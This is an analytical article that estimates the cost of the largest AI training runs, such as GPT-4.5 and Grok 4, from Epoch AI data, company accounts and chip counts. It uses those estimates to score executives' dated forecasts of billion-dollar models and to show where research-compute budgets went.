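OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after a training run that Epoch AI thinks lasted from May to September 2024. Epoch AI had better evidence about the machines, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, than about the amount of computation. It therefore estimated three quantities, each with a range it considered 80 percent likely to contain the true value.

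| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size, in H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run, in days | 90 | 165 |
| Rental price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The geometric midpoints of the three ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which imply a cost of roughly $390 million. If the three inputs vary independently, the cost has a 90 percent chance of being between about $170 million and $900 million, and only about a 3 percent chance of exceeding $1 billion. Using the high figure in every row gives $1.2 billion, but all three are unlikely to be that high at once.

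GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 therefore cost about the same, given how uncertain both estimates are. Both cost much more than OpenAI's other models from that period. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, at roughly $1 million per 10^24 operations. At that rate, GPT-4o would have cost $10 million to $50 million.

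The o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, probably added less. Epoch AI assumed that training each one took 1 to 30 percent as much computation as training the model it was built on, presumably GPT-4o or its smaller version. The estimate for Sora Turbo, a video model, has the widest range, from 10^24 to 10^26 operations, or about $1 million to $100 million. These estimates are consistent with Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI's final training runs together took about a tenth of the $5 billion it spent on research compute in 2024. If that is right, GPT-4.5 accounted for most of the spending on final runs.

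### Has anyone passed $1 billion?

An undated summary of Epoch AI's research lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost in Epoch AI's model database over time, up to July 2026. By then the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 after adjusting for inflation. GPT-4's amortised cost was $40 million, so the record would be about $400 million, which is consistent with Grok 4 holding it. The database apparently contained no billion-dollar run a year after Grok 4's release.

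This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models and often adds them later. The record cost for a given month can therefore rise afterwards. The chart also ends in July, so it can't show the cost of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI ranked highest on its capabilities index in November 2026.

Past trends suggest that at least one training run should have cost $1 billion by then. If the cost of the largest runs kept growing by a factor of 3.5 a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would have passed $1 billion in about February 2026. At the slower rate that Cottier and colleagues measured, a factor of 2.4 a year, it would have done so in about May. But a trend doesn't reliably predict costs in any one year, and the most expensive model of a year may not be the newest or the best.

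### What a company's accounts can rule out

An AI developer's accounts set an upper limit on the cost of its training runs. If a company spent $433 million on computing in a year, it did not carry out a $1 billion run that year. Finding this limit doesn't require chip counts or prices, and the limit applies even to models the company never released or mentioned. But it is usually far above the true cost, because computing spending also covers experiments and answering customers' queries.

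An estimate of a training run's cost must also include the chips. A developer that buys its hardware pays up front and records the purchase as capital spending, so its computing expenses for a year can be much lower than the cash it spent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing from cloud companies, so their yearly computing expenses include the cost of the chips. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, about a twentieth of its computing expense, so that expense can leave out little of the cost.

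The totals below cover training and serving together. The last column sets a $1 billion run against each of them.

| Company and period | All computing | Research and training | $1 billion as a share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.43 billion | – | 231 percent |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $2.5 billion | – | 40 percent |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | 15 percent |
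| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | – | 5 percent |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | 15 percent |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $8 billion | 6 percent |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | about $50 billion | – | 2 percent |

These figures vary in reliability. Anthropic's figures for 2026 come from its prospectus. Its figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports, as do OpenAI's, and OpenAI's figure for 2026 is planned spending.

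### Anthropic: under $10 billion in three years

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) gives Anthropic's compute spending for 2023 as $433 million. Even if Anthropic had used every chip it rented that year for one model, it would have cost less than half of $1 billion.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's total spending on computing at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, using figures from the news site The Information. Adding 2023 brings the total to about $9.7 billion, which includes all of Anthropic's experiments and everything it did for customers. No single Anthropic training run in those three years could therefore have cost $10 billion.

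Anthropic's total computing spending in 2024 leaves little room for a $1 billion run. Epoch AI estimates that the company was spending at a rate of $3.6 billion a year by the end of December 2024, up from an average of $2.5 billion over the year. At the December rate, all of its computing for a hundred days cost about $980 million, so a $1 billion run of that length would have needed slightly more than everything Anthropic had, even when its spending was highest. The upper end of the estimate is $4.5 billion a year, which would raise the hundred-day total to $1.2 billion, but Anthropic would still have had to stop serving customers to do the run.

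Anthropic had more room for a $1 billion run in 2025. It spent $4.1 billion on training that year, according to The Information's reporting, which Epoch AI sets out in its breakdown of the company's expenses. A $1 billion run would have taken about a quarter of that. The direct costs of serving customers took another $2.7 billion, or 60 percent of Anthropic's $4.5 billion in revenue. The "training" figure appears to cover all research compute, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative because it is unclear exactly how the accounts behind the reports define their terms.

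Figures from the prospectus make the leaked total of $6.8 billion for 2025 believable. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, or about $1.2 billion a quarter. The leaked total implies that it spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, or $2.2 billion a quarter, which is between the early 2025 rate and the $3.3 billion it spent in the first quarter of 2026.

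Spending then grew quickly, reaching $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Part of the last increase came from higher prices. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the third quarter's computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts, according to the filing. The same training run would cost more under those commitments without using more computation.

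Anthropic's total of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026 doesn't by itself rule out a $10 billion run that year, but its revenue nearly does. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $17 billion for the third quarter. Those sales required a great deal of computing. The table shows how much would have been left for research at different serving costs.

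| Serving cost per dollar of revenue | Spent on serving | Left for all research and training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $6.7 billion | $12.2 billion |
| 30 cents | $10.0 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 40 cents | $13.3 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 50 cents | $16.6 billion | $2.2 billion |

In 2025 Anthropic spent 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving its models. At that rate, serving would have cost $20 billion in these nine months, more than Anthropic's total spending on computing, so it must have taken a smaller share of revenue. To leave $10 billion for research, it would have had to fall below 27 cents per dollar, and Anthropic would then have had to spend all of its research computing budget on one run. A $10 billion run is therefore practically impossible, but a run of $1 billion or $2 billion would fit easily within the budget.

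The amended prospectus also discloses about $895 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, up from at least $540 billion in the original filing a week earlier. Tully found that 70 percent of the value of the main agreements in the original was non-cancellable. These commitments are for later years and cover serving models as well as training them, so they don't show what past runs cost.

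The ceiling will also become harder to interpret. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, the company plans to equip data centres that other firms run for it. One agreement covers $63 billion of Broadcom chips, with deliveries from 2027. As Anthropic buys or leases more of its own equipment, more of the cost will appear on its balance sheet and less in each quarter's expenses.

### OpenAI: room for $1 billion from 2024

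The best evidence of OpenAI's spending in 2024 is a set of documents shared with investors that September and shown to journalists. They list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure is only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research compute $2 billion and the total for research and training $5 billion. With three years, the total would be $6 billion. The documents' figures for the final quarter were forecasts.

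Either way, OpenAI did not do a $10 billion training run in 2024. A $1 billion run would have used a fifth of the $5 billion. There is a small chance that GPT-4.5 cost $1 billion to train, since the high end of Epoch AI's assumptions allows for that cost.

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says the company divided its computing about equally between serving users and research. That leaves roughly $8 billion for research, which is less than a single $10 billion training run would have required.

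OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. That is too little for a $100 billion run but enough for a $10 billion one. Spread evenly over the year, the budget pays for $13.7 billion of computing every hundred days, so a hundred-day, $10 billion run would use nearly three-quarters of the company's computing during that time. If half of the budget again goes to serving, only $6.8 billion is left for research every hundred days, and a $10 billion run would take at least 146 days, with no other research.

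A $1 billion run is much more plausible. GPT-4.5, at $390 million, accounted for about 8 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The same share of $25 billion in 2026 is $2 billion. This is a rough guess based on one model, and the uncertainty about GPT-4.5's cost alone gives a range of about $0.9 billion to $4.5 billion. Still, OpenAI's largest run of 2026 cost less than $1 billion only if it took less than 4 percent of that year's spending on research compute, half of GPT-4.5's estimated share.

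Planned budgets are less reliable ceilings than past spending, as Anthropic's 2026 figures show. *The great compute crunch* (Whizy Kim, April 2026) cited a report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year on training and running their models. If OpenAI's share was $50 billion, Anthropic expected to spend about $15 billion, but it had spent $18.8 billion by the end of September.

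### Ceilings from chips

Google, Meta and SpaceX (now merged with xAI) do much else besides train frontier models, so their accounts are of little use for estimating training costs. But Epoch AI has estimated how many chips each developer had available in December 2025, in H100 equivalents. The cost of renting all of them for a hundred days at $2 an hour each is a ceiling on the cost of a training run at that time.

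| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | A hundred days on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | $8.4 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | $7.6 billion |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | $5.7 billion |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | $4.8 billion |
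| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | $3.0 billion |

None of the central figures reaches $10 billion. The upper ends for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are $10.5 billion and $12.2 billion, but a run could have cost that much only if the developer had stopped everything else.

The ceilings are probably too high. Anthropic spent at a rate of $3.7 billion per hundred days in the first quarter of 2026, about two-thirds of the figure in the table, even though it was adding chips. It may pay less than $2 an hour because it uses many Amazon and Google chips under long contracts. Epoch AI also took its figure for Anthropic's capacity mainly from OpenAI's memo to investors, and OpenAI may have overestimated its competitor's capacity.

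At the end of 2025, all five developers had enough chips for a training run much larger than Grok 4's. SpaceXAI had the fewest, but it could have supplied the 246 million chip-hours used for Grok 4 in 17 days, and $1 billion worth of chip-hours in 34 days. A shortage of chips therefore did not keep any of the developers below $1 billion.

A $10 billion training run also became more feasible during 2026. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 or 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year. At 2026 prices, a $10 billion run lasting a hundred days needs about 4.3 gigawatts. That would be most of either company's capacity, whereas previously such a run would have needed more than all of it.

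### Why the cost of a single run is still an estimate

DeepSeek published the chip-hours behind its cost figure. The chip-hours for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 are estimates, inferred from executives' remarks for Grok 4 and partly from satellite images for GPT-4.5. Satellite images can show how large a data centre is, but not how many of its chips were used to train a particular model or how often the run stopped.

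The price also depends on the contract. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 is $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the price alone can double the cost. One company can also pay quite different prices for comparable computing in the same quarter, as Anthropic did with its more expensive short-term contracts.

It is also unclear where a run begins and ends. Developers now release many versions of a model, and each may involve more training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o used between 1 and 100 percent as much computation as the original training, so counting them as part of the same model could double its cost.

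Company accounts can't settle these questions, because they combine thousands of jobs in one total. The totals also aren't quite comparable between companies. When Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing and includes it in its expenses, whereas OpenAI did not pay for the computing that Microsoft used when it sold OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks this difference could shift its estimates of the companies' computing by 10 to 25 percent.

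Anthropic has begun to disclose a little more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders can't see what is happening inside AI developers, and includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its own computing. Publishing such figures regularly would lower the upper limit on estimates of a training run's cost, by separating the computing used for research from the computing used to run models for users. Calculating the cost of one model would still require its chip-hours and the price the company paid for them.

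## Which dates have passed, and which predictions came true?

Taken as forecasts of the cost of a single training run, Amodei's predictions were roughly right for 2024 and far too high for 2025. They all came true, some of them early, if he meant the cost of a cluster. Two of his claims run until December 31, 2026, and by early December a single run was unlikely to fulfil either. The leaders of the other four companies rarely dated their cost predictions, and their dated claims about chips, computation and power have a mixed record.

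### The scoring rules

Each claim keeps the speaker's wording, and its deadline is the last day of the period he named. The deadline for "in 2025" is December 31, 2025, and for "early next year" it is March 31 of that year. A claim is "met" as soon as the event happens. Until the deadline, a claim that hasn't been met is "not yet due". After the deadline, it is "missed" if the best evidence is that the event did not happen. If the evidence conflicts, the claim "cannot be judged". Hedges such as "may" and "perhaps" don't change the verdict, because it depends on whether the event happened, but a missed claim is a smaller mistake if the speaker hedged.

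Judging predictions with vague amounts requires a threshold. A prediction of "on the order of $1 billion" or "closer to $1 billion" counts as true if a training run cost at least about $320 million, which is halfway between $100 million and $1 billion on a logarithmic scale. "A few billion" requires at least $2 billion.

This section judges each predicted price under three readings. It compares predictions read as the cost of the final training run with the best published estimate for the largest known run, and predictions read as the cost of a cluster with the price of the most expensive single site in operation, including its chips.

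The research compute behind one model can be estimated as either 2.2 times the final run, the median in Cottier and colleagues, or ten times, the ratio in Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024. A claim can be judged only if both estimates put the cost on the same side of the predicted price.

| Amodei's claim | Last day | Final run | Research compute behind one model | Cluster cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
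| Models costing more than $1 billion appear in 2024 (Meyer's paraphrase) | December 31, 2024 | missed | missed | met |
| Models "on the order of $1B" from "multiple players" in 2024 | December 31, 2024 | met, if training counts | met, if training counts | met |
| Models in training in April 2024 are "closer in cost to $1 billion" | March 31, 2025 | met, narrowly | met | met |
| "Perhaps even $10B" in 2025 | December 31, 2025 | missed | missed | met |
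| "A few billion" in 2025 | December 31, 2025 | missed | cannot be judged | met |
| "More towards $5 or $10 billion" in 2025 and 2026 | December 31, 2026 | not yet due | not yet due | met |
| "May go to above $10 billion" in 2026 | December 31, 2026 | not yet due | not yet due | met |

### $1 billion models in 2024

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in mid-2024 at an estimated cost of $390 million. xAI trained Grok 3 mostly in the last four months of that year, for roughly $580 million at most. Both figures are above the $320 million threshold, and the models came from different companies, as Amodei had predicted. But neither model was released until February 2025, so his 2023 prediction came true only if models count from when they were trained. His April 2024 version allowed for releases in early 2025.

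Given the uncertainty in the estimate for GPT-4.5, there is only about a two-in-three chance that it cost more than $320 million, the point above which a cost is closer to $1 billion than to $100 million on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale that point is $550 million, and the chance that GPT-4.5 cost more than that is about one in four.

Meyer's version of the forecast, that models costing *more than* $1 billion would appear in 2024, did not come true for either training runs or research compute. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main release that spring, probably cost $10 million to $50 million to train, and ten times the upper figure is still only $500 million.

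Amodei's $1 billion forecast was too easy to meet if it is applied to the cost of a cluster. GPT-4's chips, servers and networking had already cost about $800 million before he made the forecast. At Musk's price of $50,000 per chip, each of the 24,000-chip clusters that Meta was using in early 2024 would have cost about $1.2 billion.

### The $10 billion model of 2025, worked in full

Amodei's boldest forecast to fall due so far is the one in Amodei and Midha of "several billion, perhaps even $10B" in 2025.

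The largest known training run of 2025 was Grok 4's, and Epoch AI put its cost at $490 million. The $10 billion forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about 20. Even the lower part of his range, taken as $4 billion, was too high by a factor of about 8.

A larger run could have escaped notice, but the developers' budgets and chip counts almost rule out a $10 billion run. Even if a company had carried out a $2 billion run that outsiders have not identified, the $10 billion prediction would still be five times too high.

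The research compute behind Grok 4 would have cost $1.1 billion if it was 2.2 times the final run, and $4.9 billion if it was ten times. Under this reading, the forecast was too high by a factor of about 9 at the lower multiple and about 2 at the higher one.

The cost of clusters gives the opposite verdict. The table lists the most expensive operating site with a published estimate at each date.

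| Date | Site | Power, in megawatts | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Colossus, xAI | about 300 | $7 billion, hardware only |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon for Anthropic | 398 | $15.1 billion |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 | $23.7 billion |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 | $34.5 billion |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 946 | $35.8 billion |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 | $39.3 billion |
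| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 | about $47 billion |

The estimate for the original Colossus comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The later costs come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Colossus 2*, except the last, which is the site's June cost per megawatt multiplied by the larger size Epoch AI reported in late November. The cost of a third site, OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, reached $31.2 billion on November 1, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

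On these figures, the cost of the largest cluster passed $10 billion between March and June 2025, at least half a year before the deadline. That cluster was New Carlisle, which Amazon had built for Amodei's company, Anthropic. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Even if the June cost estimate for New Carlisle was too high by that factor, the site cost nearly $11 billion.

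DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) put the same campus, with all 30 planned buildings, at $11 billion. Epoch AI estimates $15.1 billion for just the seven buildings that opened within the first seven months of construction. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure leaves out most of the chips. If so, the verdict on the cluster depends on counting the chips, which the price of a computing cluster should include.

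### "A few billion" in 2025

By November 2024 Amodei had lowered his expectation for 2025. He told Fridman that the leading companies would "go to a few billion" that year (DCD added "dollars" in brackets). If "a few billion" means at least $2 billion, Grok 4's run cost a quarter of the minimum.

This is a surprisingly large error for a forecast made less than two months before the year began. He could already see Anthropic's orders for 2025, and the company alone went on to spend $6.8 billion on computing. He may have been right if he meant the full cost of developing a new model, because the two multiples put Grok 4 at $1.1 billion and $4.9 billion, on either side of the threshold. But if he meant the cost of a cluster, his forecast was too low, since New Carlisle had cost $23.7 billion by the end of the year, far more than a few billion.

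### Two claims that expire on December 31, 2026

In April 2024 Amodei told Klein that the cost of models would move "more towards $5 or $10 billion" in 2025 and 2026. The Decoder printed the forecast, but a longer extract on the blog New Savanna (2024) includes the sentence before it, where he multiplied the number of chips by the time they run and called the result "essentially dollar value", because "you rent them by the hour".

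That is the clearest definition of cost in any of his forecasts, and it refers to rental cost, not the price of a cluster. He could have been including the chip-hours used for experiments, but he had been describing bigger models that run for longer on more data, which suggests he meant only the final training run.

By that definition, no known run has reached $5 billion, and the record on Poleg's chart was still in the hundreds of millions in July 2026. The rough estimate for OpenAI's largest run of 2026 is $0.9 billion to $4.5 billion, which is entirely below $5 billion. But "more towards" is a loose phrase. On a logarithmic scale, anything above $2.2 billion is closer to $5 billion than to $1 billion, so a run in the upper half of the estimated range could arguably fulfil his prediction.

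The claim that costs "may go to above $10 billion" in 2026 is even less likely to come true for a single run. Even if OpenAI used all its research computing, such a run would take about 146 days, so it would have had to start by August 7 to finish in 2026.

No single site was large enough to complete a $10 billion training run in time. At 2026 prices, a hundred-day run on all of Colossus 2, at its size in late November, would cost just under $3 billion. A run on all of New Carlisle, at its October size, would take almost 14 months to reach $10 billion. A developer would therefore have had to link several of the largest sites, most of which were smaller for much of the year.

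The total research compute behind one model could come closer to $10 billion. Reaching that figure would take 40 percent of the roughly $25 billion that OpenAI's 2026 budget allows for research computing. If the total is 2.2 times the cost of a $2 billion run, it comes to $4.4 billion, but if it is ten times, it comes to $20 billion. Unless the companies publish more detail, it will probably be impossible to tell after December 31 whether this claim came true.

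His later forecast of $100 billion clusters is for 2027.

### Claims from the other four companies

Most of the other dated claims are about chips, computation or power, so they get one verdict each, in the units the speaker used.

| Claim | Last day | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: the model in training on 100,000 H100s will be the world's most powerful "by every metric by December" | December 31, 2024 | missed |
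| Musk: Colossus will double to 200,000 chips within a few months | March 2, 2025, allowing six months | met |
| Suleyman: Inflection will have models 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months | March 2025 | missed |
| Zuckerberg: no one-gigawatt data centre in 2025 | December 31, 2025 | met |
| Zuckerberg: Llama 4, planned for 2025, will take almost 10 times the computation of Llama 3 | December 31, 2025 | cannot be judged |
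| Suleyman: developers will be training models 1,000 times larger within three years | September 2026 | missed |
| Suleyman: a $10 billion training run is at least five years away | September 2028 | not yet due |
| Altman: Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure venture, over four years | January 2029 | not yet due |

xAI missed Musk's December 2024 deadline for Grok 3 and launched the model in February 2025. Musk also said on July 22, 2024, that training had begun on 100,000 H100s, but Epoch AI's record of the site shows only about 25,000 there on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2. The same record shows 200,000 on February 17, 2025, five and a half months after Musk promised to double the cluster.

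Zuckerberg's forecast about power was accurate. In December 2025, New Carlisle had the most computing capacity of any site Epoch AI tracked, and its computing equipment could draw 626 megawatts. Epoch AI adds 20 to 50 percent for cooling and other overheads, for a total of 750 to 940 megawatts.

His claim about Llama 4 is much harder to check. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 but held back the largest, Behemoth. Without a figure for the computation Behemoth used, we can't compare Llama 4's total with Llama 3's.

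Suleyman's forecasts of size were much too high. In the 2023 interview with Amodei, Patel mentioned estimates that GPT-4 took around 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or 50 times as many, and it came out four months after Inflection was supposed to reach 100 times as many. Inflection was no longer competing by then, because Suleyman and most of his staff had moved to Microsoft in March 2024. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they reached roughly 330 times GPT-4's computation by September 2026, a third of what Suleyman had predicted for developers in general.

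His cost forecast has held up so far, since there is still no sign of a $10 billion run more than three years later. A run of that size in 2027 or the first half of 2028 would prove him wrong, though his forecast would still have been closer than Amodei's.

The table leaves out Altman's "trillions of dollars", which had no deadline, and Musk's $10 billion budget for Tesla in 2024, which fits none of the three readings.

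### Does the cluster reading rescue the forecasts?

A reader who waits until after the event to define "cost" can count almost any forecast as correct. The $10 billion prediction was wrong by a factor of 20 if it meant the price of a training run, but it came true six months early if it meant the price of a cluster.

In the speakers' defence, some of them did say "cluster". Amodei used the word for his 2027 figure, and he was right in his undated remark about aircraft carriers, since New Carlisle alone had passed that price by June 2025. Fridman's question was also about data centres, so the interview itself supports the cluster reading.

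But the speaker's estimate of costs at the time helps show what they meant, without relying on hindsight. Amodei's figure of $100 million for the top models of 2023 is far below the price of GPT-4's hardware. The $1 billion he gave Fridman is within a factor of three of the cost of the GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 training runs, but not of the cost of the Colossus cluster, which had about $5 billion of hardware.

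Amodei also told Midha that costs would rise by a "factor of 100". Any definition of cost allows a fair test of that prediction, as long as the starting and final figures both use it.

| Kind of cost | GPT-4 | Largest known by the end of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, rental | $78 million | $490 million | 6 times |
| Final run, amortised | $40 million | $490 million | 12 times |
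| Research compute behind one model | $90 million | $1.1 billion to $4.9 billion | 12 to 54 times |
| Cluster | $800 million | $23.7 billion | 30 times |

None of these costs rose a hundredfold. The comparison between clusters makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because GPT-4's $800 million leaves out the building and its power supply, while New Carlisle's $23.7 billion includes everything. A hundredfold increase from $800 million would have meant an $80 billion cluster in 2025, and no site had reached that price by late November 2026. If the predictions are read as being about clusters, the $10 billion figure therefore holds up only when the price of a model in 2023 is compared with the price of a data centre in 2025.

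The same definition also has to apply to every forecast. If "a $10 billion training run" could mean a run on a $10 billion cluster, Suleyman's forecast failed in June 2025. He plainly meant the cost of the run itself, so it would be unfair to count the cluster's cost against his forecast or in favor of Amodei's.

The fairest single score for each of Amodei's 2023 and April 2024 forecasts is based on the cost of the final run, or of the research compute behind one model if he was using "cost" loosely. It is less clear which reading fits the Fridman forecasts, but reading them as forecasts about clusters doesn't make them accurate. He would have put the $10 billion cluster in 2026, and New Carlisle passed that price in 2025.

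### How other people graded the forecasts

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, predicted in 2023 that a group would spend more than $1 billion to train a single large model within a year. Its scorecard in *AI predictions for 2027* records a miss, with the comment "let's give it another year". The report was grading its own forecast, but Amodei predicted nearly the same event, and the grade agrees with the verdict above for models costing more than $1 billion. The grade appeared in the 2024 edition, before GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 was released.

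A later page from the State of AI Report describes the same forecast as "overtaken by events". It doesn't name a model, a developer or a sum, so it adds little evidence that a billion-dollar run has happened. The authors grade their own predictions, and they found that their misses had more to do with timing than direction.

Tom's Hardware was more favourable in 2024, when its article on the Tangen interview concluded that Amodei's billion-dollar estimate was on track. The article noted that Nvidia's new B200 chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 each and that data centres had received more than 3.8 million graphics processors the year before. These hardware figures support the prediction only if it refers to the price of a cluster. A billion dollars would buy at least 25,000 B200s, but a hundred-day run would use up only about a tenth of their value, or around $100 million.

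The most useful outside check on 2025 comes from the AI Futures Project, which in early 2026 reviewed the predictions in *AI 2027*, its scenario of extremely fast AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that growth in computing was mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. The group's best guess was that no leading company had carried out a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though it called its uncertainty "extremely wide". It was comparing amounts of computation, which gets cheaper each year, so a run of GPT-4.5's size in late 2025 would have cost no more than GPT-4.5 did, far below "a few billion".

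Researchers who extended the past trend in training costs made more accurate predictions than the executives. Epoch AI used the trend measured by Cottier and colleagues to predict a billion-dollar run by 2027. The same trend gives about $460 million at the end of 2025, close to the estimated $490 million for Grok 4. The match is partly luck, because both numbers are uncertain by much more than the gap between them. But even if Grok 4 cost four times as much as Epoch AI estimates, the trend would still have been closer than the $10 billion forecast.

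## Where did the money go if not into single training runs?

Most of the money went to experiments, other research, and running finished models for customers. At the three companies whose research budgets outsiders can compare with their released models, final training runs accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of spending on research compute. In early 2025 developers also had too few chips for a run anywhere near $10 billion, and for a time they had cheaper ways to improve a model.

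### How fast the budgets grew

Josh You found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and at an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much.

Computing budgets kept pace with Amodei's later forecasts. His forecast of $10 billion in 2026 implied growth of 3.2 times a year, which is between the two companies' rates. But budgets fell well short of his boldest forecast, the hundredfold rise in two years that he described to Midha. Anthropic's whole computing budget grew only about sixteenfold between 2023 and 2025.

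### What two Chinese developers disclosed

Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research compute spending in 2024, but that estimate covered only one company in one year. In January 2026 two smaller developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their listing documents showed how much they had spent on research compute. Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs and compare it with that spending.

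They took the latest twelve months that each company had reported, then looked at the models it released in the twelve months starting one quarter later, because a developer pays for the work months before a release. For most models, Epoch AI's database gave the number of arithmetic operations in training. They converted operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

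The H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips reach in practice, which Denain and Wu put at 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $2.2 million. The cost falls to $1.2 million at 35 percent and $1.50, and rises to $5.6 million at 15 percent and $3.

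To estimate how this uncertainty affects the result, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each time, they used the same price and utilisation rate for all the models, because they assumed market conditions affect every model alike. An error in the price therefore doesn't cancel out across models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
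|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent | $27 million |

The estimate of how much of MiniMax's budget went to final training runs depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. The company published too little about it for a firm cost estimate, so Denain and Wu used a range of $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They considered this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent, but this is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. If Hailuo 02 had cost the full $51 million, final runs would have taken about 46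 percent of the budget.

Z.ai's share is more likely to be too high than too low, because its disclosed figure covers fees paid to outside computing providers but leaves out its own hardware, which would add to the research total.

The article also gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The same amount of reinforcement learning costs more at lower utilisation, so the shares depend partly on which range the calculation used. All the shares are of spending, and final runs probably took a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

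Three companies are a small sample, and only OpenAI was a frontier developer. Its figure dates from 2024, and there is no comparable one for Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic came closest to providing one in September 2026, when it published a snapshot of its computing. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the disclosure, reports that safety work received 6 percent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July. Its table of the published figures has no entry for final training runs.

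### Experiments before the bet

Testing before a large run is well documented. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits the money. Anthropic has a team for this called Science of Scaling. Its head, Ted Moskovitz, described the work as turning "compute into smarter models", and Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* presents it as a way to reduce uncertainty before using the compute. Air Street is an investment firm, so it has some interest in making the industry look disciplined, but Douglas gives the same account.

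It is less clear how much the experiments cost. Denain and Wu's figures show only what remains after subtracting the final runs, and that includes every other kind of research compute as well as the experiments.

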